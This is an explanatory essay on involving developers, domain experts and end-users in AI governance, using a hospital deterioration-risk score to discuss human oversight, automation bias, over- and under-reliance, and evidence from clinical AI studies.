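# Involving developers, domain experts and end-users in AI governance to keep human judgement in decisions made with machine learning

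## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures by which an organisation decides whether to use an artificial-intelligence (AI) system, how to use it and what checks to apply. Many of these systems are machine-learning models, programs that extract patterns from past data and apply them to new cases instead of following rules written in advance. Banks use them to recommend for or against a loan, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may need attention. Such organisations are often advised to involve developers, domain experts and end-users in governing the model, so that people keep exercising real judgement over the decisions it feeds into. This advice rests on several separate claims about what people know and how they behave, and some of those claims could be true while others are false.

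### A hospital and its risk score

Suppose a hospital wants an ordinary kind of warning system to catch patients on its general wards whose condition is about to worsen. It buys a model from a software vendor or has its own data team build one. Every hour, the model uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results to score, from 0 to 100, the risk that the patient will need intensive care within a day. When the score passes 60, an alert appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse checks on the patient and decides whether to call a physician, who decides on tests, treatment or a transfer.

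The developers are the people who build, train or adapt the model, including the vendor's engineers and the hospital's own data staff if they retune the model on local records. The domain experts are people with professional knowledge of the field, here intensive-care physicians and experienced ward nurses, whether or not they see the model's scores. The end-users are the nurses and physicians on shift who work with the scores. One person can be both a domain expert and an end-user, such as a physician who advises on the design and later answers alerts. The patients are affected persons, since the model is used in decisions about them but they do not operate it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

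Other writers group the same people differently. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) put developers and deployers on one side and users and affected persons on the other, because they want to move decision-making authority from the first side to the second. A ward nurse doesn't fit well on either side, since the nurse works for the deployer but probably had no say in the purchase. End-users and affected persons also overlap. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues (2026) point out that patients and their carers increasingly use symptom chatbots and similar tools directly. Their panel at Geneva University Hospitals began with 31 people, including 11 health professionals, 4 software developers, 4 patient partners and 3 medical students. They wanted students because students are forming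 their habits with AI now.

### What governance covers

Governance starts before a model is built. Jauhar and colleagues list questions that usually come first, including whether the problem needs AI and whether good data exist. In the hospital, someone should ask whether nurses miss deteriorating patients because they lack a score or because there are too few nurses at night. Someone also has to decide what counts as deterioration. If the developers use transfer to intensive care as the marker, the model will learn to predict which patients got a bed there, and those are not exactly the patients who needed one.

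*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with care providers, technology firms and patient groups. It covers tools that hospitals buy as well as those they build, and advises buyers to ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The governance group, which need not be a new committee, could include executives, compliance and IT staff, people with clinical expertise, and people who reflect the needs of staff, patients and carers. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification and CHAI a set of playbooks. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, they set baseline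 controls for each organisation to interpret in its own context.

The work continues after launch because a score may work less well over time as patients change, laboratories replace their equipment and vendors issue updates. Somebody has to watch for this, hear complaints, tell the vendor, and have the power to switch the score off permanently.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, distinguish three levels of AI governance: the industry, where legislators and standards bodies write requirements; the organisation, which turns them into policy; and the team that does the daily technical work. They call the step from policy to team the "last mile", and they worry that teams will treat external rules as paperwork. Even a thorough framework can leave this step undefined. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises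 the work under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and provides for feedback and consultation with domain experts. But Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, note that it describes outcomes without giving a concrete mechanism for assigning roles, checkpoints or escalation rules. A hospital could adopt the framework without deciding whether a night nurse may ignore an alert.

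### Human oversight and its three forms

Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) defines it as a capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene, which makes it an ability people have rather than a step in a procedure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has a stricter standard for effective oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective only if a person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. By that standard, a nurse who clicks "acknowledge" forty times a shift without looking up does not provide effective oversight, whatever the hospital's policy is.

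Oversight usually takes one of three forms:

- **Human in the loop.** A person must act before an output takes effect. The alert reaches no one beyond the ward until a nurse confirms it.
- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The alert summons the emergency team automatically, and the nurse in charge can cancel the call.
- **Human in command.** People set the system's aims and review its results in aggregate. A committee meets every month, counts the alerts and the patients who deteriorated without one, and moves the threshold or withdraws the score.

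A hospital can use more than one of these kinds of oversight at a time. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output does harm.

Writers use these labels less consistently than this list suggests. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use "human in command" for ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but also for a loan officer who approves or overrides each recommendation, which is the first form above. Suksakul and colleagues use "human in the loop" for every assigned role and point of intervention from problem formulation onwards. The narrower senses are more useful, because the person who checks an alert and the committee that chose the threshold for triggering it do different jobs and can fail in different ways.

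Kandikatla and Radeljić match the form of oversight to the risk. They rate how much influence the output has compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be, then use a grid to combine the two ratings into an overall risk. Missing a deteriorating patient is a grave error. If nurses treat the score as one sign among several, its influence is medium and the overall risk is medium-high, so they prescribe a human in the loop. If the ward acts on the score alone, influence and risk are both high, and they prescribe a human in command. The same software can therefore fall into different tiers depending on how the ward uses it. The general principle is widely shared. In its checklist, the EDPS (2026) also asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere.

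### Transparency, reliance and automation bias

Transparency is the availability of information about a system (its data, workings, limits and use) in a form that a given person can use. Bjelogrlic and colleagues observe that the word can refer to where the data came from, how interpretable the model is, whether someone can trace its operation, how it communicates uncertainty, or whether anyone has disclosed its limitations. Training code makes a risk score transparent to an engineer but not to a nurse, who may want to know how old the readings behind the score are. A patient may want to know that a score exists. An explanation is narrower than transparency. It is information provided with a single output about why the model produced it, such as a note that a rising breathing rate accounts for most of this patient's score.

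Reliance is what people do with a model's output, and appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. For example, a patient is sweating and confused, but the nurse moves on because the score is still 20, and the patient then collapses. Under-reliance means rejecting the model when it is right, as when the score climbs to 85 and the nurse blames a loose sensor, but the patient really is deteriorating. Because a score of 85 only states a risk, it is neither right nor wrong about one patient. Later events can show whether an alert, or the lack of one, was correct, but nobody at the bedside knows that yet. Appropriate reliance is therefore hard to measure as well as to achieve.

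Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants. It is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it. For example, a nurse who follows a wrong score because nothing else at the bedside contradicted it has over-relied on the model, in the sense just defined, without any bias. According to EDPS, when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person formally made it.

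### The argument as a chain

In a recent statement of the proposal, Kandikatla and Radeljić call for early and continuous consultation with developers, end-users, regulators and domain experts. They claim that including these perspectives when assessing risks increases transparency and builds public trust. The World Economic Forum's *Let's be clear* (2025) similarly recommends that companies involve the whole organisation, from data scientists to the legal department, on the grounds that collaboration increases transparency and encourages employees to support the new system.

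Consulting people is still some distance from making better decisions about patients. To get from one to the other, the argument needs something like these steps:

1. Developers, domain experts and end-users each hold knowledge that the others lack.
2. Pooling this knowledge makes the model and its limits more transparent.
3. Transparency helps people judge when to follow the model.
4. People with the authority and the time to do so act on that judgement.
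5. What they learn returns to the model, or to the rules for its use.

When the process works well in the hospital, each group contributes different knowledge. The vendor's engineers know which readings the model depends on most. An intensive-care physician knows that some heart drugs keep a patient's pulse steady even while the patient is bleeding. The nurses know that on busy mornings they take readings at six and enter them at eight. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for the governance of language models, makes a strong version of the first claim, that the knowledge of different groups is non-substitutable and no technical metric can capture all of it.

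When these people meet, they may work out together what none of them knew alone, that the seven o'clock score often rests on readings from the night before. They record this as a known limit, and a nurse who has learned of it gives the morning score less weight and takes a fresh pulse. One practitioner interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that proper oversight is possible only when people understand the input, the output and the steps in between. Bjelogrlic and colleagues build their whole case on adjustments like the nurse's. For them, the purpose of transparency is to calibrate reliance, trust and adoption, so asking and testing should settle how much information people need and what kind.

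The nurse needs to be free to act on their understanding of the score. Kandikatla and Radeljić want overseers to have the independence to question and challenge outputs. EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four necessary conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Transparency provides the information, but the other three conditions depend mostly on how the hospital designs its screens, staffs its wards and treats people who disagree with the software.

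Finally, the nurse's observation has to reach someone who can act on it. The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to set up feedback channels with vendors for this reason. The hospital may be able to fix the problem without changing the model, for example by having nurses enter the readings sooner.

### Where the chain can break

Each of these steps can fail even if the others work. The nurses may know about the late readings but not be invited to the meeting. The meeting may go well but produce a twenty-page document that nobody on the night shift opens. A nurse may read it and still defer to the score, or judge correctly but have no time to act because eleven other patients are waiting. A report about the problem may go to a mailbox that the vendor does not read.

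EDPS lists several of these steps as flawed assumptions about oversight, including that explanations improve it and that operators have the authority to decide. In one of its examples, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides, which better information about the algorithm would not have changed.

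The later steps also don't always need the earlier ones. An experienced nurse may check a model very well even if the vendor consulted no nurses when designing it. This matters because the proposal combines two activities that are easily confused. Participation means involving people other than the developers in decisions about a system, from asking their opinion to giving them a vote or a veto. Oversight of outputs means continually checking what the system produces for particular patients. Six nurses might help design the risk score and four hundred might then work with it, so the hospital would still have to pass on what the six learned to the rest. Kandikatla and Radeljić blur this distinction when they describe consultation at the planning stage as a way of embedding human oversight.

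There are reasons to connect participation in AI governance with human judgement. EDPS suggests that involving affected people helps to make operators motivated and accountable as well as capable. Xie and Cullen are more cautious. They think participatory design works only as well as its participants can reflect critically, and that technical tools for transparency depend on the same ability in their users.

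Participation can also have a purpose unrelated to the accuracy of anyone's judgement. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, drawing on earlier work by Kallina and colleagues, distinguish involving affected communities from consulting experts. Affected communities take part for the sake of democratic legitimacy, so that people whom a system might harm have a voice in decisions about it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos include a company's own developers for a different reason, to make governance work in practice. A patient representative may deserve a place on the hospital's committee even if that never changes how a nurse reads a score. Evidence that consultation makes no difference at the bedside would count against the claim that it improves oversight, but not against the argument from legitimacy. Companies have so far tried only part of the proposal. According to *What We Know about Responsible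 AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, they mostly bring in end-users to find faults in a system after building it, and seldom to shape its design or governance.

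## How people come to rely too much or too little on a model

A person reviewing a model's answer may correctly follow a right answer or reject a wrong one, but may also mistakenly follow a wrong answer or reject a right one.

| | Person follows the model | Person rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

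The balance between these four cases determines whether the person improves on the model at all.

### What a reviewer adds to a model

On a yes/no question, such as whether a mole is malignant, a person who rejects a wrong answer automatically arrives at the right one. Three numbers then determine how accurate the person and the model are together. They are the model's accuracy (*a*), the share of its right answers that the person follows (*c*) and the share of its wrong answers that the person follows (*w*):

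joint accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

The first term covers the right answers that the person kept, and the second covers the errors that the person caught.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so *a* is 0.90. The reviewer follows 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer therefore keeps 855 right answers, rejects 45, and catches 40 of the 100 errors. Joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895, slightly below the model's 0.90 alone.

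The reviewer improves accuracy only if they catch more errors than they reject right answers, that is, if (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) is greater than *a*(1 − *c*). In this example the reviewer rejects 45 right answers, so they must catch more than 45 of the 100 errors, which requires *w* to be below 0.55.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If the model is right 99% of the time and the reviewer rejects 5% of its right answers, the reviewer loses about 50 right answers per 1,000 cases, with only 10 errors to catch. Even a reviewer who caught all ten would lower the accuracy. The same habits can help when the model is less accurate. The reviewer from the first example would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time to 84%.

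The formula counts every error equally, although a hospital would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one deteriorating patient. It also doesn't apply directly to tasks with more than two possible answers, where someone can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. And the reviewer usually doesn't know *a*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who later evaluated it found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and could hardly have worked out these error rates themselves.

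### Telling influence apart from agreement

A person who gives the same wrong answer as a model may have reached it without the model's influence. The randomized study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw an AI's suggested diagnosis during the consultation with physicians for whom a suggestion was generated but not shown. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who did not see it. Much of the apparent over-reliance could therefore have been ordinary error, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance (P=.09).

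A common solution is to ask for the person's own answer, show the model's answer and then allow a revision. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) used three measures with this design in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the model's answer. Influence, which is for answers on a scale, is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the model's. Other researchers call this ratio the weight of advice. If a physician first puts the chance of cancer at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 80% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25.

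None of these measures takes account of whether the model was right. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, therefore used two more, taken from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person changed to the right answer, out of those where the person started out wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person started out right and the model was wrong. Someone who ignores the model completely scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so either figure isn't very informative without the other.

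### Why people follow a wrong answer

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers had documented both errors in settings such as aviation before current AI tools arrived. Sánchez describes an experiment on the second error, in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately put an unusually high share of AI errors in the test set, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead readers as much as a false one.

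According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military traced both complacency and bias to how people allocate their attention. A nurse with twelve patients cannot watch all of them equally, so it makes sense to spend less time on those the risk score rates as safe, but this becomes a problem when the score is wrong about one of them.

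Anchoring depends on which answer a person sees first. Someone who sees the model's answer first starts from it, looks for signs that fit it and may move away from it too little. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on diagnostic advice to physicians, offers this as a possible reason why they often failed to dismiss wrong advice. Researchers can separate anchoring from simple deference by changing when people see the model's answer. In a mammography study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the investigators shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. They showed the AI's rating either before the radiologists' own reading, to see whether they simply followed it, or afterwards, to see whether they gave up a correct first impression. People may also anchor on their own first answer, so asking for it first could lead them to reject good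 advice.

Vigilance fades when errors are rare. If a nurse handles 40 alerts per shift and one alert in 200 is wrong, five shifts may pass between errors. Every check in between confirms that the model was right, so the nurse learns that checking is pointless. Feedback about outcomes can weaken this effect. Fogliato and colleagues asked 493 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. In one condition, participants who had received no feedback during the first 15 cases later agreed with the model 76% of the time, compared with 66% for those who had learned the true outcomes. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians had trouble learning that an AI system wrongly divided fictitious patients into those with high and low sensitivity to a treatment, even though they treated the patients and saw the results.

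Checking also takes effort. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches half of the errors it looks for. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer catches one error per hour of checking. If it is wrong 1% of the time, catching one error takes ten hours. A busy person who checks less as the model improves may be making a reasonable trade, though not from the point of view of the patient whose case contains the error. This mechanism has experimental support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Bailey et al., 2026) found that reliance on an AI tool in pathology rose under time pressure.

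Finally, following a model can make a decision feel like someone else's responsibility. A loan officer who approves a bad loan against the model's advice has to explain why, but one who followed the advice can point to the model. In the Polish employment offices discussed earlier, some managers discouraged overrides. Thomas Dratsch, the lead researcher on the mammography experiment described below, told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. But Sánchez points out that a clinician could be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a right one, so the law may push clinicians either way. The evidence that people follow models specifically to avoid blame is more limited than the evidence on effort and time.

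### Radiologists and nurses who followed wrong advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in AI-assisted medicine is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

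| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is large in every group, although experience reduced it. But the table only compares the radiologists' ratings after right and wrong suggestions. It doesn't show how they would have rated the same images without a suggestion, so some of their mistakes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Sánchez adds that wrong suggestions were far more common in the experiment than in systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even expert readers, but not how often this will happen in a hospital.

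Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested a group closer to the ward nurses in the hospital example. They recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each one, participants learned whether they had been right and gained or lost points.

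The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16%. In the formula, *c* was about 0.84 and *w* was 0.50. Because the recommendations were right only 48% of the time, the participants improved on them, choosing correctly in 66% of cases. With the same habits and a model that was right 90% of the time, their joint accuracy would have been about 80%, well below the model's own. They would probably have accepted more of such a model's recommendations, which would raise *c* but might also raise *w*.

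This was a pilot study, and the researchers didn't verify participants' professional credentials. Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case. They failed to record 50 decisions, which the researchers counted as rejections. Excluding these decisions changes the results only slightly, to 52% of wrong recommendations accepted and 13% of correct ones rejected. Participants could also correctly reject a recommendation without naming a better diagnosis, which made the task easier than a real consultation.

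None of these experiments captures very well how vigilance fades. A radiologist who sees 12 errors in 40 images has good reason to stay alert. Errors might be even easier to miss in a hospital where the model is wrong once a week, but an experiment to test this would need to be very long.

### Stated trust and actual following

Organisations often survey their staff about whether they trust an AI tool, but the answers are a poor guide to what people do with a particular output. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. Before learning which recommendations were correct, participants rated the wrong ones 0.77 points lower on average. They seemed to have some doubts about the wrong recommendations, but still accepted half of them.

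The gap was clear in the fifth case, the first with a wrong recommendation. In one of the two groups, the average trust rating dropped from 5.38 to 3.56, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation. These 16 may not have noticed anything wrong, since the drop could have come from participants who spotted the problem and rejected the recommendation. Either way, a hospital that measured only trust would have seen it fall, as it should, and missed the accepted errors.

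Trust can also make people follow a model's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who reported more trust in a system were more likely to take its advice when it was right, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answer when it was wrong. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice. Encouraging staff to trust a model more could therefore increase both *c* and *w*, and whether this improved decisions would depend on the model.

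### Right advice that people reject

Küper and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of under-reliance. They showed 24 images of skin lesions to each of 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and arranged for it to misclassify 5 of the 24 images.

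The AI barely changed the dermatologists' decisions. When the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist ended up with the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The 86% may not reflect good judgement, because people who rarely change their answers will rarely be misled. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI alone was right in 79% of cases.

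The formula shows how much the missed corrections lowered the dermatologists' accuracy. The AI was right 4,237 times, and the dermatologists ended with the right answer in 2,986 of those cases. Even if they had also caught all 1,115 of the AI's errors, their accuracy would have been only 77%, still below the AI's. The scoring may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion therefore got no credit. But the weight of advice, which does record such moves, averaged only about 0.1.

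In other experiments, clinicians were more willing to change their answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, an earlier web-based study of melanoma images, dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 46% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, they were right in 33 of 104 cases. Although clinicians followed the AI most of the time, under-reliance led to more wrong diagnoses than over-reliance.

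*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. It reports that examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They used a correct suggestion to fix their own mistake in only 8%.

People can also choose not to consult a model at all. At Penda Health, a healthcare provider in Kenya, clinicians used an AI consultation tool in 47% of visits eight months after its introduction. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, some physicians bypassed it because they felt confident managing the complaint themselves. This may have been sensible for simple complaints, and usage figures alone can't show whether the tool would have helped.

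### Experience protects against bad advice and good advice

The proposal to involve domain experts assumes that they are better at judging when to follow a model. Experience seems to protect people from wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with the false markings. The very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

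But experienced people also give up more of the benefit when the model is right. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience were somewhat less likely to accept correct advice and more likely to resist wrong advice. Bailey et al. found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the model, and warn that this could lead them to underuse accurate suggestions. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66% of disagreements, compared with about 80% for junior residents. The professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. In the formula, experience lowers both *c* and *w*. If a model is very accurate, a hospital could get worse decisions by having its most senior physician review the model's advice than by having a junior colleague do it, though the senior physician would be the better choice if the model were poor.

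People can selectively reject a model's wrong outputs when they have other information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers at a child-welfare service who screened reports with the help of a risk score. The workers often rejected the scores that were wrong. This finding matters because it comes from real work, where a wrong score could affect a family. Call workers hear what the caller says, so they can compare the score with an independent account. A study participant who sees only one image and one suggestion has much less to compare.

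### When only the label changes

People may also judge the same advice differently because it comes from a machine. *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article by Parker (2026), describes a preregistered randomized experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed the same student work with the same recommended grades, but the researchers told some that an AI had recommended the grades and others that a human grader had. When experts thought a recommended grade was too harsh, those who believed it came from an AI raised it more. Parker reports that the resulting "fairness gap" was 22% larger under the AI label.

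The direction of this result is easier to interpret than its size, because Parker doesn't give the number of experts or the gap in marks. Parker also defines the gap in two ways, first as something each group of experts showed and later as the difference between how people correct machines and how they correct peers. A larger correction isn't necessarily fairer either, since the experts who saw the AI label were better reviewers if the recommended grade was too harsh, but worse if it was accurate.

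In *Do as AI say*, by contrast, it made little difference whether physicians were told that diagnostic advice came from an AI or a human colleague. They often failed to dismiss wrong advice from either source. Both results could be right because the tasks are so different. A grader can be generous to a student without doing much harm, whereas a physician who departs from a correct diagnosis may harm the patient. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that people defer to machines more than to other people.

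### When a pair beats the better of the two

A stricter test is whether a person and a model together outperform both the person alone and the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments that made this comparison, found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two. The losses were in decision tasks, and combinations tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI alone. This fits the arithmetic above, because a person who is more accurate than the model has a better chance of recognising its errors, while a less accurate person is likely to reject many right answers for each error caught.

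Küper and colleagues' dermatologists did slightly better with the AI than without it, but much worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a similar result from a randomized trial of 50 physicians who worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but stronger models may make this kind of gap harder to close, because they make fewer errors for people to catch.

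Results from breast screening are more encouraging. Sánchez reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure with two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists and AI together beat the better of the two working alone. But a hospital choosing between an AI tool and its current practice may care more about the comparison MASAI made.

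Sánchez suggests that these results differ because some outputs are easier to check than others. Looking at the region that the AI has marked takes a radiologist seconds, while checking a written diagnosis requires much of the reasoning needed to reach one. No trial in the review tested this explanation directly, but it agrees with the experiment in which people corrected fewer errors when correction took more work.

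### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper on AI in healthcare, that researchers pay too much attention to whether people follow a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. They give four reasons. People often use part of a model's advice, which an accept-or-reject measure can't record. A model may play a different role in an experiment than in a hospital, where its output might appear after the physician has placed the order. The model's task may be only one part of the clinician's, so a wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test that helps the patient. Finally, clinicians may find unplanned uses for a tool, such as explaining a decision to a patient or a colleague.

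There is good evidence for the first and last of these. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes clinicians thinking aloud as they used AI information to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall condition, and form and evaluate treatment plans. Measuring only whether they accepted or rejected the AI's output would have missed most of this. It would also miss what happens when a nurse gets a false alert, visits the patient and notices an infected drip line.

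These objections weaken some of the findings above more than others. Dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study could use a slider to take partial account of the AI, and they still moved only about a tenth of the way towards it, so a forced yes-or-no choice wasn't the only reason for the low reliance. The objections apply more strongly to Choudhury and colleagues' figures, because their participants could only accept or reject and couldn't ask for another test. The objection about unrealistic roles applies to nearly all of the experiments, including those that show under-reliance, so the wrong answers people accept in a web survey don't predict the harm on a ward.

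Even so, outcomes alone don't show how people used a model. The GPT-4 trial measured the quality of physicians' reasoning and found no clear benefit, but it couldn't show whether they had ignored good suggestions, written poor prompts or accepted bad suggestions along with good ones. These problems need different remedies, and records of when people followed the model and when it was right would help to distinguish them. Some decisions are also close to binary regardless of the process around them, such as whether to call a woman back after a mammogram or approve a loan.

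Sivaraman and colleagues partly accept this. They would keep measures of trust and reliance, but suggest using them in more realistic tasks and also measuring whether clinicians achieve what they set out to do. Patient outcomes then show whether a tool helps or fails, and the reliance rate is most useful for working out why. Deciding which outcomes count takes knowledge of the work, so they want clinicians to be core collaborators throughout the research.

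## What developers, domain experts and end-users each contribute to a model

Deciding which outcomes count is one of several choices that people make before a model advises anyone. Each choice takes knowledge that some groups have and others lack. For the hospital's risk score, the division looks roughly like this:

| Choice | Who knows most | What can happen without them |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Nurses and physicians on the ward | The score warns about patients whom staff were already watching |
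| The quantity to predict | Domain experts | The model predicts something convenient that differs from what matters |
| The data and labels | Staff who record the data, and experts who can judge the labels | Developers treat a late or missing entry as a fact about the patient |
| The measure of success | Domain experts and developers together | A good average hides a large number of false alarms |
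| The alert threshold | All three groups | Alerts exceed what staff can check |
| The place in the workflow | End-users | The alert reaches someone who can't act on it |

### Choosing what to predict

A health system may want to find the patients who most need extra care, but its database has no column for need. The developers have to pick something the database does contain and hope that it stands in for need well enough.

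*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex conditions for extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

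An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. The error was the choice of cost as the measure, and noticing it required someone who knew why a sick person might have low medical bills. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that all the professional groups involved may have had gaps in their knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost. Compliance staff may have known too little about fairness metrics to audit the algorithm, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This explanation is plausible, but it is not evidence of what any of these people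 knew. Patients who had struggled to get appointments might also have spotted the problem.

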